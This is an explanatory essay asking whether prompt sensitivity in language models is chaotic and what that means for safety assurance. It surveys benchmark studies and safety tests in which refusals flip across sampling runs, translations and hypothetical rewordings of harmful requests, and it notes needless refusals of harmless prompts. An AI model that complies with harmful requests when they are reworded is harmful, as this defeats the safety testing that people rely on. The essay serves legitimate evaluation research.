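# Is prompt sensitivity in language models chaotic, and does it matter for safety assurance?

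## Prompt sensitivity, chaos and safety assurance defined

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. Small changes that preserve the prompt's meaning, such as rewording a question or adding a line break, can change the continuation. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes in response to such changes. It makes models harder to compare. It is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to claim that a model is safe, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in one wording may comply with it in another.

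Some researchers describe this sensitivity as chaos in the mathematical sense. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, treat the prompt as the starting point of a path and the model's internal numbers as the point that moves along it, and they conclude that language models show "hallmark signatures of chaos". If that is right, it ought to worry people who test models, because chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead. Weather is chaotic, for example, and forecasters can't reliably say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three weeks away.

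### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and embeddings of 896 numbers (Jones, 2026, *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*).

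The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 24 in that model. Each layer computes an update from the current numbers and adds it to them. One part of the update, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the rest works on each token separately. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), this is x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ)), where x(ℓ) is all the numbers at layer ℓ and f is that layer's update. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary.

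So far nothing is random. Any randomness enters when the software picks the next token. It gives a token with logit z a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with logits 2.0 and 1.9. The gap between the top two logits, here 0.1, is the logit margin. The leading token has a probability of 52.5% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 0.1, and its probability approaches 100% as T falls towards zero. In that limit, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding or temperature zero.

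At any higher temperature, the software draws the token at random according to the probabilities. The draws come from a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same draws. The serving software described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) accepts a seed with each request, so even a sampled answer can be reproduced.

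The model then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the whole stack again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes. One different token near the start changes the input to every later pass.

Greedy decoding should therefore give exactly one answer per prompt, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order of additions inside the model can depend on how many requests the server is handling together, so other people's traffic can change the last digits of a user's logits. When the top two logits are nearly equal, this can change the token.

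A perturbation is any small change to an input, whether to the text or to the numbers that represent it. The smallest possible change to text is a single character, and even that can replace one embedding with a quite different one. The numbers in an embedding can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so Jaca and colleagues perturbed embeddings rather than wording to control the size of the change. This matters because chaos is defined in terms of arbitrarily small differences.

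### What chaos means

Chaos is a property of a dynamical system, which is a rule that takes the present state of something to its next state, applied over and over. Mathematicians have not agreed on one precise definition; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) goes through several and lists counterexamples to them. The usual conditions, though, are easy to state. The rule contains no randomness. The motion stays within bounds. It never settles into a repeating cycle. And nearby states separate exponentially, on average, as follows:

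d(t) = d(0)·exp(λt)

Here d(0) is the starting gap between two states, d(t) is the gap after t steps, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate of separation. Gaps grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. The formula can hold only while the gap is small, because two points in a bounded region can be no further apart than the region's diameter.

The standard example is the logistic map, x → 4x(1−x), which takes a number between 0 and 1 to another number between 0 and 1. Start it once from 0.2 and once from 0.200001:

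| Step | First start | Second start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200000 | 0.200001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.585421 | 0.585381 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 0.147837 | 0.148746 | 0.0009 |
| 11 | 0.503924 | 0.506483 | 0.0026 |
| 12 | 0.999938 | 0.999832 | 0.0001 |
| 15 | 0.003936 | 0.010723 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.820014 | 0.031369 | 0.79 |

By step 20 the two paths are unrelated. To see why, we can write x as sin²θ. Then 4x(1−x) equals 4·sin²θ·cos²θ, which is sin²(2θ), so each step of the map doubles the angle θ. The gap between two angles doubles too, so the exponent is ln 2, about 0.69. The doubling stretches small gaps, and the squared sine folds the result back into the interval from 0 to 1. Together, stretching and folding let paths in a system separate exponentially while staying bounded.

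The gap in x doubles at each step only on average. Between steps 11 and 12 it shrank more than twentyfold, because both paths were near 0.5, where the curve 4x(1−x) is almost flat. Over the whole run, growth still outweighs such shrinkage. Farid gives the number of steps a gap of size δ needs to reach size one as about ln(1/δ)/λ. With δ equal to a millionth and λ equal to ln 2, that is 13.8/0.69, or 20 steps.

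That formula also shows why chaotic systems are so hard to predict. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately, to a billionth, extends the forecast by only ten steps.

### What chaos is not

Plenty of systems react strongly to small changes without being chaotic, and a language model has at least three ways of doing so.

Randomness is the easiest to rule out, because a chaotic system started twice from exactly the same state follows the same path both times. Two answers sampled at temperature 1 can differ even when the prompt is identical, because the model's tokens are drawn at random. Rerunning a prompt with new seeds therefore measures how much the answers vary from sampling, which is not evidence for or against chaos.

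Outputs can also jump at a decision boundary. In the earlier example of two tokens with logits 2.0 and 1.9, suppose a rewording lowers the higher logit by 0.11. Greedy decoding now always outputs the other token, although at temperature 1 the first token's probability falls only from 52.5% to just under 50%. The output changes because a small change in the logits crosses a threshold in a single step, with no exponential growth. If the margin had been 3 instead of 0.1, the same rewording would not have changed the greedy choice.

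Boundaries between outcomes can be simple or intricate. Farid illustrates this with an oscillator that can come to rest in either of two wells while an outside force shakes it. Under weak forcing, a smooth curve divides the starting points that end in the left well from those that end in the right. Under stronger forcing, the boundary is fractal, with bands of each outcome interleaved. Small perturbations don't change the outcome for a starting point far from a smooth boundary, but where the bands interleave, hardly any starting points may be far from a boundary. An output that flips after a small change to the prompt is therefore compatible with either kind of boundary nearby.

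The remaining case, strong but finite amplification, is the one most easily mistaken for chaos. A calculation that multiplies an error by 1,000 and then stops is very sensitive, but it has no long-run rate of separation, because it has no long run. One pass through a language model is a calculation of this sort, with between 6 and about 100 layers. Researchers can still take the total stretching over those layers, average its logarithm per layer, and report a finite-time Lyapunov exponent. Farid holds that over layers only this finite-time version makes sense. A positive value means that a perturbation grew during the pass, and no more than that. (The largest amplification that a function allows anywhere is its Lipschitz constant, which can be enormous for a function with no chaos in it.)

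A good exponential fit doesn't establish chaos either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can fit an exponential to any growth in error. Its example is the map x → 1.1x. Started from 0.5, this map never repeats, and the gap between two neighbouring starts grows by 10% at every step, so its exponent is positive. But nobody would want to call this chaos, because the values grow towards infinity and nothing folds them back.

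These distinctions matter in practice. Random variation averages out over reruns, measuring the logit margin gives warning of a jump, and finite amplification has an upper bound that mathematicians can at least try to compute. Better knowledge of the starting point improves prediction so little only in a truly chaotic system. Jones found chaos in language models, with positive finite-time exponents, but in a loop that feeds the model a weighted blend of its possible next tokens instead of one chosen token. Jones treats that loop as a different system from ordinary text generation, so whether ordinary generation meets the definition is a separate question.

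### Weather and climate

Even if prompt sensitivity in language models is chaotic, some aspects of a model's behaviour could still be predictable. The atmosphere is the best-known example of a chaotic system that is predictable in some respects.

*Predictability of the Climate System*, from the UN's climate panel (the IPCC), describes the atmosphere and ocean as chaotic and puts the practical limit of detailed weather prediction at about two weeks. Climate scientists can still make projections for decades ahead because they predict averages rather than the weather on particular days. The explainer *Why should I trust scientists’ climate projections for 50 or 100 years* illustrates this with Chicago, where scientists use climate models to project the average August high over the 2030s, not the high on August 15, 2035. The high on a given day depends on the earlier state of the air, while the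 average depends on things that stay fixed or change slowly, such as the positions of mountains and oceans, the Earth's orbit and the composition of the atmosphere.

Modellers even use the instability deliberately. For one large set of climate simulations on the Climate Data Gateway, they made groups of 20 runs from the same starting state by randomly changing the air temperatures by around 10⁻¹⁴ of a degree. Runs like these develop different weather, and averaging them shows the warming they share.

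The logistic map behaves the same way. Suppose any value below 0.1 counts as a failure. Predicting whether step 1,000 is a failure would require knowing the starting point to about 300 decimal places. But over a long run, for almost every starting point, close to 20.5% of steps fall below 0.1, so the paths from 0.2 and 0.200001 should have the same failure rate even though they are very different in detail.

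Relying on averages has two problems, and both apply to language models. First, an average is steady only as long as the conditions behind it are. If the 4 in the logistic map is changed to 3.3, the path soon alternates between 0.48 and 0.82, with no failures. Similarly, adding greenhouse gases shifts the climate. Second, an average may not help a person who is in the path of a storm. The IPCC's *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007) compares climate projection to life expectancy: the average age of death for men in industrialised countries is about 75, but that figure can't be used to predict when any particular man will die.

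### Assurance and the claims it rests on

In engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. In ISO (2019), the vocabulary standard for systems and software, the essential concept is stating claims and supporting them with argument and evidence. A second edition, ISO (2025), was published in December 2025. On this view, "the model is safe" is too vague to assure and must be replaced by a claim definite enough for evidence to count for or against it.

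Two kinds of claim matter for prompt sensitivity. A robustness certificate is a proof, sometimes holding with a stated probability, that no perturbation up to a given size, tested or not, changes the output. A sampling-based safety claim estimates how often a model fails from a finite set of tested prompts and answers. If testers send a model 2,000 harmful requests and find 10 unsafe answers, they might infer a failure rate of around 0.5%. That estimate applies to similar requests with the same temperature and layout, scored by the same person or program.

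Now suppose they change the layout of all 2,000 prompts and run the test again. They find 10 unsafe answers, but 7 of them are to requests that the model refused the first time. Each of those 7 is a flip, a change of verdict on the same item between two runs or two wordings. The claim about the rate of unsafe answers still holds, but the results cast doubt on any claim that the model refuses one particular request. If that request is for help with a weapon, whether the model refuses it may matter more than the overall rate.

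Real models may or may not behave like this invented one, which has unstable answers but a steady average. Does the prompt sensitivity of language models meet the definition of deterministic chaos, or does it only resemble chaos? Either way, how much does it weaken the proofs and test results that people might use to claim that a model is safe?

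## How wording and format change scores on capability tests

Much of the evidence on prompt sensitivity comes from benchmarks, which are capability tests with fixed questions and known answers. Researchers insert each question into a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout around it, and report accuracy, the percentage of questions that the model gets right. A new template can lower measured accuracy even when the model's answers are still right, because scoring software often fails to recognise a right answer in an unfamiliar form. Part of the dispute about prompt sensitivity is therefore about how answers are scored.

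### The first large effects

The best-known early measurement comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They split prompt formats into parts, such as the punctuation after a label, spacing, capitalization and the numbering of options, then swapped parts to make new formats that mean the same to a human reader. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy, which they call the spread.

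The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. In one task, sorting short passages by the type of stereotype they involve, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among the four types would score 25%, so the version with colons must have pushed the model towards wrong answers rather than merely confusing it.

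The 76-point figure is the gap between the best and worst formats tried on a single task, so it can only grow as researchers try more formats. When Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats instead of ten, the largest spread reached 87.6 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 56.2 for GPT-3.5. These maximums come from the tasks most sensitive to format, and GPT-3.5's median spread over the tasks was only 6.4 points.

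They also tested whether accuracy changes predictably as the format changes. They built chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along each chain. It did so in about a third of chains, which is the share expected if the three accuracies were in random order. Accuracy therefore varies irregularly between neighbouring formats, and results from a few formats are a poor guide to how a model will score on similar ones.

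Salinas and Morstatter (2024) popularized the comparison with chaos in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*. They gave 11,000 questions from 11 tasks to ChatGPT (the late-2023 version of GPT-3.5) and three sizes of Llama 2, all at temperature zero, and varied the prompt in 24 ways. Adding one space at the end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers.

Accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.4%, though, a net loss of about 22 right answers. The other changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Some of the 500 changes may also have happened on a plain rerun, since hosted models can vary even at temperature zero. Some variations lowered accuracy more. Asking for the answer in XML, a data format, cut ChatGPT's accuracy to 74.4% and LLaMA-2-70B's from 65.0% to 56.2%.

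The butterfly in the title is only a metaphor, since Salinas and Morstatter didn't measure a rate of growth.

### Measuring sensitivity question by question

Because accuracy can stay still while hundreds of answers change, researchers needed measures that compare answers to the same question. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For each question they take every pair of wordings and average the absolute difference:

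S = (sum of |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

Here Y(p) is the score under wording p. For right-or-wrong questions, S is the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of the same question get different verdicts. Twelve wordings make 66 pairs. If the model is right under 6 wordings, 36 pairs disagree and S is 0.55. If it is right under 11, 11 pairs disagree and S is 0.17. The PromptSensiScore is the average of S over all questions, and Zhuo and colleagues generally treat a score below 0.1 as robust.

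Among eight open models from the Llama 3, Qwen1.5, InternLM2 and Mistral families, Llama3-70B-Instruct was the least sensitive to the prompt. Size alone didn't explain the results, since the Qwen1.5 models had similar sensitivity scores from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Answers changed less when the model had given the correct answer a high probability, which fits the idea that many answers flip where the logit margin is small.

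Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, work with probabilities instead of verdicts. Suppose there are N wordings x₁ to x_N, and the model answers wording xⱼ with the text yⱼ, which is Lⱼ tokens long. Their index for that question is:

ψ = 1/(N(N−1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · |log( P(yⱼ|xᵢ) / P(yⱼ|xⱼ) )|

For each question, ψ measures how much the probability of the model's answer to one wording changes under another wording. It is the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, divided by the answer's length and averaged over all pairs of wordings. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the questions.

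For example, suppose a model gives the same one-token answer to two wordings, with a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.6 under the second. The PromptSensiScore is zero, because both answers are marked the same. But ψ is ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, so POSIX detects the loss of confidence before any answer changes. POSIX also needs no answer key, and neither does the sensitivity measure for classification tasks that Errica, Sanvito and colleagues (2025) define in *What Did I Do Wrong?*

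Chatterjee and colleagues computed POSIX, a prompt sensitivity index, for eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice questions, the index was 0.11 when they paraphrased the question and 1.11 when they changed the template. The second figure means that a new template typically changed the answer's probability about threefold per token. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing usually mattered more than changing the template.

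A high POSIX can be harmless, however. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that two answers can mean the same thing in different words, and the model may then give each answer a very different probability under the other's prompt than under its own. Accuracy scores have a similar weakness when the scoring software accepts only one particular wording.

### How much of it is bad scoring?

The results of Sclar and colleagues already suggested that the scoring method affects how sensitive a model appears to be to format. When they checked whether the model's output began with the expected answer, 24% of single edits to the format moved accuracy by at least five percentage points. When they checked which of the allowed answers had the highest probability, 11% of edits did.

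Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring method accounts for much of the sensitivity that earlier researchers reported. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks, half of them multiple-choice, with 12 prompt templates for each and greedy decoding throughout. They compared rigid scoring with scoring by a judge, a language model that reads the question, reference answer and reply and decides whether the reply is right.

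For multiple choice, the rigid method compares the probabilities of the allowed options as the next piece of text and counts the most probable one as the answer, regardless of what the model would actually write. This can misidentify the model's answer when a template leads it to write something else first. For example, one of the 12 templates asks for a reply that starts "I have chosen option", so the natural next word is "I", and the probabilities of the options at that point may have little to do with the one the model would go on to choose. On one of the open-ended benchmarks, the rigid method counts words shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years".

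On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scoring method strongly affected how much results varied between templates. Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of the four open models was also more consistent under the judge. The average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

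When Hua and colleagues checked this by replacing the Gemini judge with GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-2's standard deviation stayed at about 0.005. The standard deviation also fell for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 0.14 to 0.018, so the steadiness isn't just a feature of newer models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, software that recognises equivalent formulas gave rankings as steady as the judge's, so rule-based scoring can work if the rules are good enough. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) is consistent with this. In 140,000 outputs from four models, differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on whether software could extract an answer at all.

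This is good reason to distrust the largest early figures, especially since Sclar and colleagues used both of the scoring methods that can fail this way. Hua and colleagues didn't rerun those tasks, so their results don't show how much of the 76 points would remain under other scoring methods.

Some rankings remained unstable even with the judge. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so 0.50 means the order still changed considerably. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) varies the wording of the judge's prompt and finds that judges can be unreliable themselves.

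### Steady averages, unstable answers

Hua and colleagues also had three students mark answers by hand, which provides the paper's most useful evidence about single answers. For each benchmark, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others.

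| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as further evidence that templates have little effect. For average accuracy that's fair. But on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of half a percentage point, about one question in seven still changed its verdict under some template. (Twelve templates give each question many chances to fail, so the chance of a flip between any two of them is lower than that.)

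An invented example shows how both things can be true. Suppose a model answers ten questions under four wordings:

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | all right | all right | all right | all right |
| 6 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 7 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 8 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
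| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | **70%** | **70%** | **70%** | **60%** |

The number of correct answers never varies by more than one, but the answers to four of the ten questions switch between right and wrong. The PromptSensiScore is 0.25, well above the level that Zhuo and colleagues call robust.

The average stays steady here because gains offset losses, but nothing guarantees that they will. Suppose a rewording changes whether 100 of 1,000 answers are correct. If each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the changes are independent, the net change will typically be around √100, or 10 answers, which is one percentage point. If all 100 changes are losses, accuracy drops by ten points.

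When rewording a question turns a right answer into a wrong one, it can also be hard to say whether the model is at fault. In an example from *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025), LLaMA 3.1 correctly named the city where the Blue and White Niles meet. Asked instead for the "geographical location", it answered "Sudan's confluence". This was marked wrong because the expected answer was Khartoum, but the rewording arguably changed the question. Razavi and colleagues also tried to predict which wordings would fail, and their best method was right only about two times in three on that set of trivia questions.

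### Results from 2026

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, took more care to preserve the meaning of the questions. They filtered their rewordings automatically and had people check about 1,250 of them, and the checkers accepted 92% to 98% as asking exactly the same thing. The team tested 13 models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and open Llama and Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters), all with deterministic decoding. Accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but in the worst case, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across the rewordings for 23% of questions.

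Those flips did not always cancel out. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, all 13 models had average accuracy 3.3 to 6.4 points lower across the wordings than on the original wording. This may be because the original problems were in the models' training data, which would raise scores on the original wording.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report a much bigger number in *The Wording Effect*. They gave eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters about 20 rewordings of each question. On average, the share of questions a model got right under at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it got right under every wording. On GSM8K, Microsoft's Phi-4 got 99.2% of questions right under at least one wording and 38.2% right under every wording. Its ordinary score was 93.4%.

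The 38.2% combines failures under different wordings, so Phi-4's accuracy under any single wording could be much higher. If each of 20 rewordings had an independent 5% chance of making a model get a question wrong, the model would answer only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of questions correctly under all 20, even though its accuracy under each rewording would be 95%. Thakur and colleagues also used only language models, not people, to check that the rewordings kept their meaning. In their opening example, the rewording turns a problem about the thickness of four books into a series of smaller questions, and Phi-4 replies that there isn't enough information, which would be correct if the rewording had left out the measurements.

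Larger and newer models appear in Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They didn't reword anything. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of each question, and sampled 20 answers with this padding and 20 without, at temperature 1. That let them estimate how the chance of a right answer changed for each question. Random sampling produces apparent changes even when the padding does nothing, so they estimated the size of that effect and subtracted it. These are some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, in percentage points:

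| Model | Average change in accuracy | Typical change per question, in either direction | Average fall among the worst-hit tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

This is probably the clearest evidence that the pattern in the invented table also occurs in large commercial models, because it doesn't depend on a single answer per question. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the five, which suggests that the problem can shrink. The questions that changed most differed from model to model, with a correlation of 0.00 between one model's changes and another's. A tester therefore can't assume that the questions that are fragile for one model will be fragile for the next.

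Zhang and colleagues ran these models with step-by-step reasoning switched off and found that more reasoning partly reduced the instability. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight models that reason before answering on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam. Across three very different prompts, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0%. When Ku shuffled the answer options, GPT-5 lost three right answers and gained two.

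A small model in the same experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, lost 130 right answers and gained 129. Its accuracy only went from 63.2% to 63.1%, but a quarter of its answers switched between right and wrong. The shuffling may not have caused most of those switches. When Ku asked this model each question five times with an identical prompt, all five answers agreed for only 45% of questions.

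GPT-5's scores were steady partly because the test was easy. A model that gets nearly everything right has few borderline questions where a change of prompt could flip the answer. But average scores can also be steady on harder tests. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested models on an electrical engineering task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the correct value in 37% to 38% of cases under each of the four prompt formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better overall, but its best format on one set of 50 cases was not the best on a new set of 100.

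These tests all have right answers, but *AlienBench* (2026), which covers newer models, asks models to describe a creature from another planet and scores how novel it is. GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 across the original prompt and five rewordings, and Claude Opus 5.5's ranged from 3.80 to 6.57. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash under the original wording, but lower than both under a rewording that asked for a being that "evolved" on the planet. Some of this variation is chance, since each wording got ten responses, and "evolved" may act as a hint. Still, the averages also moved here, so the steady averages on exam questions may not carry over to open-ended tasks.

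## How refusals and safety scores change with wording, sampling and judging

Safety tests usually have no answer key, so a person or program has to judge whether each answer is safe. In most recent studies, the judge follows written instructions. The verdict can change even when the wording of the request stays the same, because the model may sample a different answer or the judge may score the same answer differently.

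### Asking again

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, without the extra text that attackers add to get around refusals. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

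Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of answers that got the most common label:

SSI = (answers with the most common label) / (all answers)

One request for harmful instructions, for example, drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 fully compliant ones, so its index is 9/20, or 0.45. An index of 1 means all 20 labels agreed. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8.

| Model | Requests with any flip in 20 answers | Unstable requests | Any flip in 5 answers at temperature 0 | Any flip in 5 answers at temperature 1 |
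|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The range of 18% to 28% can mislead because a request counts as a flip if just one of its 20 labels is odd. Flips therefore add up over repeated answers, just as failures added up over Thakur and colleagues' 20 rewordings. Even a 1% chance of an odd label in each answer would make 18% of requests flip. The share of unstable requests is a better guide to how often the outcome is in doubt.

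Many of the flips are also mild. The average flip rate across the four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals, and to 17.8% if they count as compliance.

Flips are most common on borderline requests. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, with an average index of 0.57. By contrast, 22% of the hacking requests were unstable, and none of the self-harm requests were, though there were only 15 of those. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance about self-harm, while it is less obvious whether reproducing a copyrighted passage does harm.

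This pattern is partly arithmetic. The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt shows the behaviour of interest. If it is close to 0 or 1, repeated answers nearly always agree, and if it is close to one half, they often don't. With only two labels, the index is the share of answers that have the more common label, so an unstable request is one with an intermediate elicitation probability.

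Higher temperatures made the labels more variable but didn't make the models more compliant. The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, where full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%. Larsen thinks some answers at that temperature may have been too incoherent to help anyone.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) didn't eliminate flips, probably because of rounding. Llama gave the same text all five times for 73% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for 18%. But different text usually gets the same verdict. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 12% to 58% of greedy answers stayed identical between runs, but verdicts changed on only 1.0% to 4.3% of items. Those changes nearly cancelled out, and the study's summary score moved by 0.01 to 0.06 across reruns.

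### A hundred answers per prompt

Five answers are too few to measure a small elicitation probability. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, collected 100 answers to each of 90 prompts at temperature 0. The prompts covered 18 kinds of risk, including fraud and privacy violations. Two of the four models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, show how much depends on what counts as a failure:

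| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answers with no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma is worse on every definition, by a factor of 2.5 to 11 depending on the definition. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, and its failure rate fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8. In a separate calibration run, Gemma's failure rate rose slightly with temperature, from 5.5% at 0 to 7.6% at 1.

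Broadwater concludes that tests with only one to three answers per prompt underestimate risk. That can't be true of the average failure rate, because three answers to each of 90 prompts have the same expected failure rate as a hundred answers to each. On a scale that gives 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for one with no explicit refusal and 0 for anything worse, Gemma scored 0.978 in a three-answer test on the same prompts, while its labels from the 100-answer test average about 0.88. Chance doesn't explain so large a gap well, so the tests probably differed in something besides the number of answers.

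Repeating prompts reveals which ones fail occasionally. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports that 82% of prompt-model combinations had no failures in three answers. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after 20 to 50 answers.

### Changing the words

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, asked how much a test misses if it uses only one standard wording. They took 370 harmful requests about physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violence, and put each into five forms:

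- the original English
- a paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into another language and back
- a Chinese translation
- an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question

These changes are much bigger than an extra space, though someone who reads both languages would usually recognise the same request. Zhou and colleagues prepared all the texts in advance and sent the same ones to five models at temperature 0. If each model had done its own rewording, the results would have reflected its ability to reword as well as its safety.

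The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also ran the rewording test on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection for detecting needless refusals.

| Model | Unsafe in the original wording | Safe originally, unsafe in some rewording | Harmless prompts answered originally, refused in some rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
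| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

No rewording raised the unsafe rate for every model. Of 20 comparisons between a rewording and the original, six showed a statistically significant change in the unsafe rate, and five of those were decreases. The one significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 responses changed from safe to unsafe and 2 changed from unsafe to safe.

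An average unsafe rate can be misleading because it can hide requests that get an unsafe answer only when reworded. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the four rewordings cut the unsafe rate by about half, to between 6.5% and 7.8%. But 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other, which nearly doubles the number of requests known to get an unsafe answer.

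Testing four rewordings gives each request four more chances to fail, so some new failures would appear even if wording made no difference. Suppose each answer to a normally safe request has a 2% chance of being judged unsafe because of random variation in the answer or the judging. Then 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, of those requests would be judged unsafe at least once across four rewordings. That is about the size of the effect in the table, so the table alone can't show that wording matters.

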